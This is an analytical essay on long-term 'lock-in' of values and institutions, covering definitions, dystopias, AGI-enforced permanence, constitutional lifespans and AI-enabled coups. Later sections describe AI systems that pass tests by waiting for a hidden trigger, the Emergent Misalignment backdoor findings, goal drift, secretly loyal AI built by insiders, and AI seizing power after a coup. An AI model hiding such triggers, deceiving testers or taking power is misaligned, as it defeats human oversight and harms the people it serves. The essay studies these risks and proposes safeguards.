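| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the future is predictably worse without humans |
| A ruler who could change course but never will | No for the ruler, yes for the subjects | Yes | Only if the ruler is an AGI governing the world | Yes |
| A permanent cycle of boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can end the cycle | Yes for the cycle, perhaps not for any given year | No | Yes, if it was avoidable and affects value |
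| A contest between two would-be hegemons | Only if the result is nearly irreversible | Only if the result rules out most outcomes | Only if the winner is or becomes such a singleton | Yes, if the effect on value is lasting and predictable |
| A constitution that only democratic vote can change | Yes for the voting rule, no for other laws | Yes for the voting rule, no for other laws | Only if such a singleton enforces it | Yes for the voting rule, if it affects value |
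| A society that has reflected and is unlikely to change its mind | No | Yes | Only if such a singleton governs it | Only if it could easily have reached other conclusions |
| Settlers who spread through space until coordination is impossible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if this predictably affects value |

The most serious problem for Ord's definition is a ruler who could change course but never does. MacAskill regards such cases as central to lock-in, since people with power may keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely. A defender of Ord could count only the options of the ruler's subjects. That works for a tyranny, but in a democracy the subjects are also the rulers, so the definition would need another rule for deciding whose options matter.

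Whether an arrangement is locked in depends on which feature is meant. In the cycle of boom and bust, the state of the economy keeps changing, but the cycle is locked in because the only futures still possible are those in which every boom ends in a bust. The choice of feature also matters for the constitution that only voters can change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. In such a country, voters could change the tax rate every year, but a general could not change it by force.

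Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge a weakness in their definition. It does not distinguish the reflective society, whose people are thoughtful and remain open to argument, from one person who hastily fixes his current best guess about how society should be. Both make the future easier to predict. Ord's definition does distinguish them, because the reflective society can still change course. MacAskill's definition also involves path dependence. If careful reflection would have led any society to the same conclusions, the result does not depend on the path taken.

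The definition based on uncertainty works best for forecasting, since it covers the ruler and does not depend on anyone's options. Judging whether a case of lock-in is regrettable also requires knowing who could still change course and how much value is at stake.

### Values, regimes, wealth and coordination

Karnofsky's definition includes both power and ideology, but either can change without the other. The ruling party in the invented country might govern forever but adopt a new doctrine every fifty years, which would be lock-in of a regime. Or its doctrine might survive the party's fall and guide every later government, which would be lock-in of values. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime. He includes values that specify how to reflect on and change them, so a fixed commitment to open debate would count as lock-in of values.

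A distribution of wealth could also become fixed, even if the owners' values kept changing. MacAskill's example is the settlement of other star systems, on the assumption that defending a system is much easier than attacking it. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the groups with the most power at that time keep that power indefinitely. If an authority auctions the systems, the advantage goes to whoever is richest then. Owners might later trade or give away what they hold, but the final distribution would still depend strongly on the first.

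A lack of coordination can be locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of many independent groups that send out waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination is permanently infeasible. It would then be certain that no singleton will ever form, although uncertainty about what each colony will come to value may grow. Such dispersal would protect against a universal tyrant but also make it impossible to enforce a universal ban on anything.

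### Three kinds of lasting dystopia

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described the world without civilisation as the result of a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers for ever. He divides dystopias by who wants them.

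An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but whose structure makes it almost impossible for people to coordinate to change it. The blogger Scott Alexander invented an extreme example with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each person obeys because the others would kill her if she stopped, and they would do so because refusing to join in is also punishable by death. The system survives although every citizen hates it, so it is locked in on Ord's definition without any lock-in of values that support it.

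In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the arrangement and imposes it on everyone else. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian government rules the whole planet and its enslaved subjects have hardly any choice about how they live. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar fictional example.

A desired dystopia is a world that people mistakenly want, although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Bostrom, for example, has imagined a highly advanced society of complex and intelligent structures, none of which has any welfare that matters morally. This might happen if people handed everything over to digital minds that turned out not to be conscious. The society could look splendid from outside, and its members might insist that their lives were worth living.

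These three situations roughly correspond to different failures of institutional capacity. Alexander's citizens cannot reach a collective decision, the people in chains cannot restrain their rulers, and the inhabitants of a desired dystopia don't change their rules because they don't want to.

The boundary between enforced and desired dystopias is not always clear. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that a future dictator would probably not need to suppress a resentful population, because he could design one that endorsed him. If people in that population were surveyed, they would say they wanted the regime, so it would count as a desired dystopia. But they would want it only because the dictator designed them to, and it would serve his purposes just as coercion would.

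Desired dystopias also raise the question of who decides that the inhabitants are mistaken. Classical utilitarianism judges outcomes by total well-being. Under this view, even a permanent world where everyone lived as well as the luckiest people do today might count as a dystopia, because a future filled with the best possible experiences would contain vastly more value. Many people would find that absurd. An undesired dystopia is easier to recognise, since everyone living in it would want to leave.

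### When lock-in might be good

None of the general definitions requires the result to be bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want some things to hold predictably for a very long time, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons powerful enough to cause the collapse of civilisation. Most laws can fail occasionally without doing permanent harm, because a later government can repair the damage, but a single lapse in such a ban could end civilisation and might leave nobody to restore the ban.

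Avoiding lock-in altogether may not be possible either. If a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling into some stable state, its chance of avoiding every such state for 5,000 years is less than 1 per cent. It can avoid lock-in for longer only if that annual chance falls and remains low, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would itself require some stabilisation. They cite a principle Ord suggests in a footnote, to lock in the minimisation of lock-in.

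MacAskill has proposed something similar, a "long reflection". Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his description of it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible actions such as locking in values or spreading across the stars. Meanwhile, he would also prevent smaller lock-ins to keep options open. Somebody would have to keep the conditions for the debate very stable while its conclusions remained open to change.

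A lasting safeguard can also destroy more value than it protects. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. The government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. The future's expected value is therefore 95 per cent of its full value with the government and 99 per cent without it. The two options would be equal if the original risk were 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real government would have to estimate both the risk and the loss without knowing either well.

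Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in a particular set of values. A guardian needs much the same loyalty whether it reliably obeys only the results of fair votes or only a dictator.

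## Whether artificial general intelligence could make institutions permanent

No ruler so far has been able to rely fully on other people to preserve an institution, because soldiers change sides, heirs drop their predecessors' policies, and officials stop believing in the system they serve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these weaknesses, so that an institution run by AI systems could pursue one set of values for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

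### How governments have ended

States have often fallen to foreigners. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also weaken a government without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier".

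Rulers grow old and die, and their successors may have different aims. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks that if Stalin's attempts to make himself immortal had worked, there is an 80 per cent chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. He used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects the chance of losing power, and found that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer than the actual average of roughly 12. A new dictator is at high risk of losing power to rivals. The risk falls as he gets rid of them and then rises slowly, partly because of age, but most dictators who lose power are ousted by the people around them.

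However, an average can hide a dangerous minority. If immortality gave 98 dictators out of 100 no extra years in power and the other two 200 years each, the average would rise by only four years. Past data are unlikely to reveal such a minority because no ruler has ever been immortal.

A dictator's death often changes less than his opponents hope. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the Journal of Democracy, found that 11 of 55 dictators were at least 69 years old and concluded that their deaths would probably leave their regimes in place. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. These findings do not contradict Caplan's claim about ideology. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, survived Mao's death but soon abandoned much of his economic policy.

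New technology can also favour new values. Farming let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist. These changes could stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let a weak rival overtake it.

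Some rebellions succeed because the army joins in or stands aside, which could not happen if loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and police. Others succeed even though the government's supporters resist, and the government could prevent those only if it were far more powerful than the rebels.

Karnofsky adds that even powerful governments have had limited ability to see and control what happens in their territory. Many have also not wanted permanence, because elected officials see their job as improving people's lives. He expects technology to increase control, and suspects it may eventually leave less room for improvement.

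### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) compiles the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom. It identifies 792 constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. The paper estimates that about 7 per cent of constitutions last less than two years, half end by the age of 18, and 19 per cent survive to 50.

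Constitutions last an average of about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Their average lifespan has also shortened, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since. The risk that a constitution will end appears to fall eventually, but it peaks at around the ages of ten and thirty-five, and constitutions begin to "crystallize" only when they are nearly fifty. Too few last longer than that to estimate the later risk reliably. Even a very old constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

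If the risk of failure were constant over time, a typical constitution, with a half-life of 18 years, would have about a 1 in 26 chance of failing in any given year. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, some 55,000 times lower.

These figures are only a rough guide because a constitution can change without the regime changing, and vice versa. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions from 1844 while its government remained authoritarian. Chile kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with many amendments, after becoming a democracy. About half of all replacement constitutions take effect within three years of a change of regime.

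Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to a head of government who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Constitutions that are easy to amend can survive such ambitions. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina had their term limits lifted by amendment, and the constitutions remained in force.

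*Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton likewise attributed the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution largely to how easy it was to change. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. This is awkward evidence for anyone who hopes to preserve a fixed set of values, since Norway's constitution lasted largely because its contents could change.

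Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not think the failures of past institutions are strong evidence against future stability, because AGI might remove the causes. Every government on record had mortal staff and foreign rivals. But this argument holds only if AGI would remove all the important causes, since any one that remained could end an institution within a few centuries.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

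One of their examples, taken from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, is Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. On this account, a government can give up a powerful technology as long as nobody outside its control has it.

Guns came to Japan in 1543, when Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm on the island of Tanegashima. The local lord bought two matchlock muskets and had a swordsmith copy them. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, published by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes the important role guns played in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa shogunate to power in 1603. The shogunate then tightly restricted making and owning weapons, though gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate.

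The story that Japan gave up guns altogether comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Enomoto reports that Japanese historians have firmly rejected this story and shown that both warriors and peasants kept guns. Villagers mostly used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged crops. From the 1840s, people began to treat guns as weapons again because they feared masterless samurai and other disorder. Pressure for change therefore began inside Japan before the American ships arrived.

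The Tokugawa shogunate is a much weaker precedent than Jared Diamond's account suggests, because it did not make firearms disappear. It regulated them for over two centuries and, with no serious foreign wars, had little reason to improve them. This makes it plausible that a world government would face less pressure to change than a state with neighbours does.

### The argument in four premises

The argument takes AGI for granted and then relies on four premises:

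1. An institution can store a detailed set of values for a very long time without losing any information.
2. People can build AGI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully.
3. The institution can detect and correct any drift in its values as the systems learn.
4. If it starts with uncontested military and economic power, it can survive natural disasters and opponents.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the first and last premises as solid but are somewhat less sure of the middle two. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

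They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by forbidding almost all change. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and therefore some technological progress. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and put the probability at 20 per cent or more even on a cautious reading of their arguments. No institution could outlast the usable resources of the universe.

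### Storing values without loss

Writing let people influence the distant future far more than speech did, but it preserves little of what a writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could store whole minds, either as emulations of human brains, if that becomes possible, or as AI systems that had spent a long time learning from the founders how to handle difficult cases. Later officials could then start up a copy and ask it about situations the founders never faced.

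A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and digits can be copied exactly. Errors still occur when hardware fails, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose that there are three copies of one binary digit, and that each has a probability of 0.001 of flipping in a given year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip:

- **Exactly two copies flip:** 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 = 0.000002997.
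- **All three flip:** 0.001³ = 0.000000001.

The total is about 3 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single copy. If the institution compares the copies at the end of each year and repairs any that disagree, errors do not build up. The table shows how the risk over a million years falls as the institution adds copies.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in one year | Chance of at least one such error in a million years |
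|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Virtually certain |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

These figures are for one digit, and storing a mind would take a great many. But each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly risk by a factor of several hundred, so protecting a longer file takes only a few more copies. Error-correcting codes do much better than plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem in information theory implies that, for long messages, using a small constant multiple of the original storage can make errors arbitrarily rare.

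Errors can also occur while a computer is calculating. The remedy is to split the work into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The duplication needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles it.

All this assumes that the copies fail independently. If some event had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the stored values would almost certainly not last a million years, however many copies there were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore spread the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that no local accident could affect them all. A faulty update sent to every site could still corrupt every copy, but an institution could in principle update its sites one at a time. This premise has the best support of the four because it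 rests on established mathematics.

### What error correction cannot protect

Storing an institution's values perfectly does not settle what they mean in a new situation. For example, its founders might order it to make sure that important decisions are always democratic. If it becomes possible five hundred years later to copy a digital mind a million times overnight, the order would not specify whether each copied mind should have a vote. Comparing the stored copies of the order would not help, because they all contain the same words.

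Storing minds helps because a stored mind can think about questions that arise later. But it must learn about the new world before it can judge them, and what it learns may change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It does not prevent changes that arise when a system correctly processes new information. If a system's goals refer to "persons" or "consent", and it comes to understand those concepts differently, its goals may change even though the computer has made no error.

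They propose several ways to limit this kind of drift. For an important decision, the institution would start many fresh copies of the original judge and give each a different summary of the facts, with the arguments in a different order. If the copies reached different verdicts, the institution would know that something irrelevant was influencing them. It would also have less-informed versions of the judge question better-informed ones, and would be suspicious of any conclusion that would have horrified the earlier version. For routine work, it would often reset systems to a state it had already tested.

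Three copies of one mind are again not independent. Given the same persuasive argument, they are likely to make the same mistake, and all three would then vote for it, so a majority vote would not correct it. Varying the order of the arguments helps only if the order affects the verdicts. There may also be no fact about which verdict is right. A founder who never thought about copied minds had no view on whether they should vote, and two equally faithful interpreters of the founder could disagree about it.

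An institution whose overriding priority was to prevent drift could refuse to consider such questions, forbid the relevant philosophy, and even stop technological progress so that fewer new situations arose. Karnofsky gives the example of a virtual environment, inhabited by digital people, that resets itself whenever a key feature changes. He finds the prospect frightening. Such methods might make values very stable, but an institution that stopped progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Resetting and interrogating minds would also be seriously wrong if those minds had moral status, though that might not deter an unscrupulous founder.

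### Whether people can align the systems

The second premise assumes that people will be able to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody has solved it, but argue that lock-in would require solving only an easier version. The systems would not have to be more intelligent than people. Their values could differ slightly from the founders', as long as the founders preferred them to the uncertain choices of later generations. The institution could also use slow, expensive methods to check the systems, because nobody else would be allowed to build faster, less carefully checked rivals.

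That last advantage depends on the fourth premise. An institution can tolerate inefficient AI only once it dominates. If it needs AI to become dominant, it must first succeed in a competition where inefficiency is a disadvantage. The difficulty would be smaller if the major powers had already agreed to set up the institution together, which is the case the paper most clearly addresses.

The world could still become harder to change if people failed to align AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the most likely result would be rule by misaligned AI systems, but they leave open whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own. Misalignment would therefore weaken the case for lasting human control of the future much more than the case for lock-in in general.

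Even a well-tested system might have hidden faults. The testers could put it through simulated crises, including ones in which it had a chance to betray the institution. If they were at least as capable as the system, they could usually make the simulations convincing. But a disloyal system could pass every ordinary test by waiting for a signal that no tester can produce. For example, it might misbehave only when it saw the two large prime factors of some enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find from the number alone.

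Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AGI system more closely whenever it receives an unusual input, and inspecting its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection if it was willing to devote substantial resources to it. This claim is one of the least certain parts of their case.

### Evidence from current AI systems

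Researchers have begun to measure how easily the behaviour of existing AI systems changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training data showed users asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, which is a simple version of the hidden signal described above.

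*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents keep to a goal without further training. The researchers gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives during a long task. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process), but every model tested drifted to some degree.

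Both studies suggest that current models do not keep their values in a separate part that other learning leaves unchanged, which makes the worry about drift more than theoretical. But nobody designed these models to remain stable for centuries, and their developers were not free to sacrifice usefulness for stability. Anyone who had kept the original model could also undo the changes by going back to it. Such studies can show that drift happens and help researchers learn to detect it. However, experiments lasting weeks cannot test claims about millions of years, and a future AGI might work quite differently, so these studies cannot put a useful upper or lower limit on its stability.

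### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that immortality does not produce stable values. He was responding to MacAskill's argument that AGI systems could be immortal because they could copy themselves onto new hardware. Firms, cities and nations can go on indefinitely, Hanson replied, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, and it "consistently rots". He also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have a separate module for its values, as some people imagine.

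A program written thirty years ago may be intact and still fail, because the operating system and other programs it relies on have changed. Its owners then patch it, and after enough patches it may no longer do what it was written to do. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because it only preserves the program's digits. An institution could avoid the problem by keeping the program and everything it relies on unchanged, but only if it had complete control over everything the program relies on.

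Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly accept the point about modules. If an AGI did keep its values in a separate module, an institution would only need to protect that module. They note that human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions spread throughout the mind, and they designed their methods of resetting and supervision for AGI whose values are similarly spread out. Hanson's objection therefore defeats the simple argument from immortality, but not the argument that relies on resetting and supervision. Whether supervision can keep up with a changing world is still disputed. The record of human organisations favours Hanson, although none of them could restore a founder to his original state.

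Hanson also objects that immortal beings can still compete. He argues that stable values would spread everywhere only if one power took over the world, and he thinks MacAskill relies on a scenario in which a single AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of that scenario. He expects decentralised competition to continue, and suggests that if values do eventually converge, it may be because competition has selected the ones that help their holders win.

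### If careful reflection leads to the same values

Values might also converge because people and AI systems find good reasons to agree. This could happen if some moral claims are objectively true and careful enough thinkers can discover them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that people could stabilise many different sets of values. They accept that in this case the claim would be false for any institution that pursued philosophy seriously, because such institutions would reach much the same values even if their founders had opposite ones.

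If reflection led institutions to converge on the same values, artificial general intelligence could still make permanent those that refused to investigate certain questions. Only those institutions could preserve a distinctive set of values, so the most important early choice would be whether to allow reflection at all. Nobody knows whether reflection would lead to convergence. Human philosophers have not converged after more than two thousand years, but they have had short lives and little ability to check one another's reasoning in detail.

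### Surviving disasters and opponents

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural hazards for a million years. An AI institution would have to be considerably safer than this, and there are good reasons to think it could be. It would not be vulnerable to biological infection in a pandemic. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and the institution could use nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

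Human opponents are a harder problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme solution in which a loyal AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight AI processors cost about $10 an hour, and together they could probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching all forty million people in the invented country would cost $3.5 trillion a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After two decades at the slower rate, the cost per person would be about $2,400 a year.

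The calculation covers only hardware, and existing chip designs are approaching physical limits, but it suggests a very rich society could afford the surveillance. A dominant institution might need far less of it. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space to start a civilisation that could later return. It might not need to censor ordinary political opinions, because dissenters would have no means of overthrowing it. The three authors are most uncertain about cyberattacks, since a highly centralised world might have weaknesses that a divided one does not.

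The premise assumes uncontested dominance, which no government has ever had. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because governments of digital people could still attack one another. He gives three ways this competition might end. The first country to automate science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. Major powers might instead divide the galaxy between them and agree not to interfere with one another. Or space settlements might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would try to conquer them.

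Only the first of these would leave one dominant institution. The other two could produce many separate societies, each free to lock in its own values. If none of the three happened, military competition might still make the future predictable by favouring beings that were aggressive and did little except work and gather resources. Karnofsky also describes a world of lasting freedom and unpredictability, which people might have to protect deliberately.

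Alien civilisations would bring competition back. Hanson expects an Earth-based power to meet them in roughly a billion years, and the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite also suggest billions of years. This is a good objection to the word "permanent", but lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it need not last for ever. If a regime survived for about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, and the regime might never meet another rival.

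### Feasible and likely

Even if all four premises are true, people may choose not to build a permanent institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it possible that almost nobody would create one whose goals they could not later change. The powers able to build one would also have to agree on what to preserve, or one of them would have to defeat the rest. These obstacles are larger than the expense.

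AGI might make it easier for two governments that distrust each other to reach an agreement. They could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Each side could then rely on the terms even if the other later regretted them. Today's treaties lack this kind of enforcement because the governments that sign them also control the armies that could break them.

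Values might also become stable without an institution designed to preserve them. If people stopped ageing, invention ended, and AI systems could pursue every goal equally well, several historical causes of change would disappear together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this combination is not very unlikely.

Leaders might also start to build stable institutions simply to survive and keep their positions. If AI sped up wars and changes of power, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated century, these leaders would have a reason to fund central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Much of the cost would be fixed, so extending an arrangement that kept them secure for fifty years to five thousand might cost relatively little more, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that other costs could rise the longer an institution was meant to last.

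## Entrenchment by people who hold power

Permanent rule could arise without anyone planning it, if the measures that secure a government for one decade also make the next few easier to survive. Most rulers have only wanted to keep office for the next year and stay out of prison afterwards. Until now, rulers have depended on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people could prevent permanent rule by refusing.

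### Orders that people can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Because autocrats depend on their subjects, they give some weight to what those subjects want. AI that replaced the subjects would give autocrats less reason to do so.

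The threat of refusal also restrains rulers when nobody refuses. A ruler who expects his troops to disobey an order will usually not give it, so many of the restraints on governments leave no trace in the record. In the invented country of the first section, the police know who has begun to organise against the ruling party, but the officers have cousins in the opposition and will have to live in the same towns afterwards. If the party replaced the officers with machines, it would still know who the organisers were, and it would no longer depend on people who might object to acting against them.

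A government would only have to automate the work in which refusal threatens its survival, and could leave schools and hospitals to people. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mention an army and police force of drones and robots that suppress uprisings on command. Somebody would still have to maintain the robots, at least at first. A few hundred technicians might then hold the power that a few hundred thousand soldiers hold now, but a ruler could watch, pay and frighten such a small group much more easily.

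### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three risk factors.

One route to entrenchment is AI that is loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the institution or the law. Getúlio Vargas had the army's support when he abolished Brazil's constitution in 1937. Political scientists call this a self-coup, a seizure of power by someone who already holds office. A president whose army consisted of AI systems built to obey him would not have to ask for its support.

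Another is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an insider with enough access, could train systems that appear to serve the customer but actually serve the plotter. An army might test a fleet of robots running these systems, find nothing wrong and deploy it. Testers might miss the loyalty because of hidden triggers like those described in the previous section. The plotter may not have to corrupt many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed in barracks. And if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, one loyal generation could pass its loyalty to the next.

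The last is exclusive access to capabilities that help with seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) links this danger to internal deployment, a company's own use of systems it may not have released. Governments know little about what these systems can do or how the company uses them. Ordinary conspiracies need many people and leave written records, but a plot that used internal AI systems might need very few people. The plotters could be company staff, outsiders who gain unauthorised access, or the AI system itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch if industry were growing fast enough.

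Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each of these. Developers would set rules forbidding their models to help with coups, and enforce those rules against their own executives. Auditors would search the systems for secret loyalties. Companies would share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no single group had exclusive access. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy military and other critical systems from more than one supplier.

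A military AI that declined unlawful orders would play the role that the Alpha officers did. However, somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful, and somebody else may be able to change the rule with a software update. If the president controls the updates, he can remove the rule that restrains him. Buying from several suppliers makes the rule harder to remove, provided no one person can alter all their systems. Sharing powerful capabilities helps keep a company's executives in check, but it may also help the biologist with the pathogen.

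These rules may be easier to agree on early. Powerful people do not yet know which of them could stage a coup, so most of them would gain from a rule that stops everyone. Once one of them has a clear lead, he has much less reason to accept such a rule.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him. He would lack enough human supporters to control those systems afterwards, so they might keep that power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but the commenter concluded that a reckless attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, even if the plotter gained nothing. Nobody has yet staged a coup of this sort, so the argument rests on reasoning about what future systems could do.

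### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a short period of secure power might grow into an indefinite one. Leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to make themselves very likely to last another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name echoes longevity escape velocity, the idea that medicine might one day add more than a year to life expectancy every year.

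MacAskill gives the lengths of the periods but no probabilities, so the table uses invented ones to show what the idea requires. In one version, the chance of failure is 10 per cent in every period. In the other, it starts at 10 per cent and halves with each new period.

| Periods survived | Years since the start | Chance of lasting this long if each period carries a 10% risk | Chance if the risk halves each period |
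|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No limit | for ever | 0% | 81% |

If the risk of failure stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime's chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If the risk halves each period, it runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent and so on. These risks add up to only 20 per cent even over an infinite number of periods, so the chance of surviving them all levels off at about 81 per cent. The regime's long-run survival therefore depends on whether the risk of failure keeps falling from one period to the next.

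Even the version with a constant risk per period favors the regime's survival, because each period is twice as long as the one before, so the risk per year halves each time. The yearly risk falls from about 1 in 95 in the first period to 1 in 49,000 in the tenth, which lasts 5,120 years. If it stayed at 1 in 95, the regime would have practically no chance of lasting all 10,230 years.

A starting risk of 10 per cent is also low by historical standards. A constitution with the 18-year half-life that Elkins and colleagues found has about a 32 per cent chance of failing in its first decade. If a regime's risk started at that level and halved each period, its chance of never failing would be about 48 per cent. If the risk stayed at 32 per cent per period, its chance of lasting 10,230 years would be 2 per cent.

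If a regime's risk of ending falls over time, most of the danger to it comes early. In the table's last column, a regime that has survived for 30 years has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Its opponents would have to act in the first decades, when the regime might still look like an ordinary government with an uncertain future. MacAskill likewise thinks the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A group can also entrench its rule in stages, first securing its own position and only later making particular laws permanent.

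In his most surprising example, which is a favourable one, the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have persisted in modified form for more than two centuries. If the country led the development of superintelligence, and AI-enforced institutions then preserved those values, the founders would have influenced the very long-term future without having had the means to control it.

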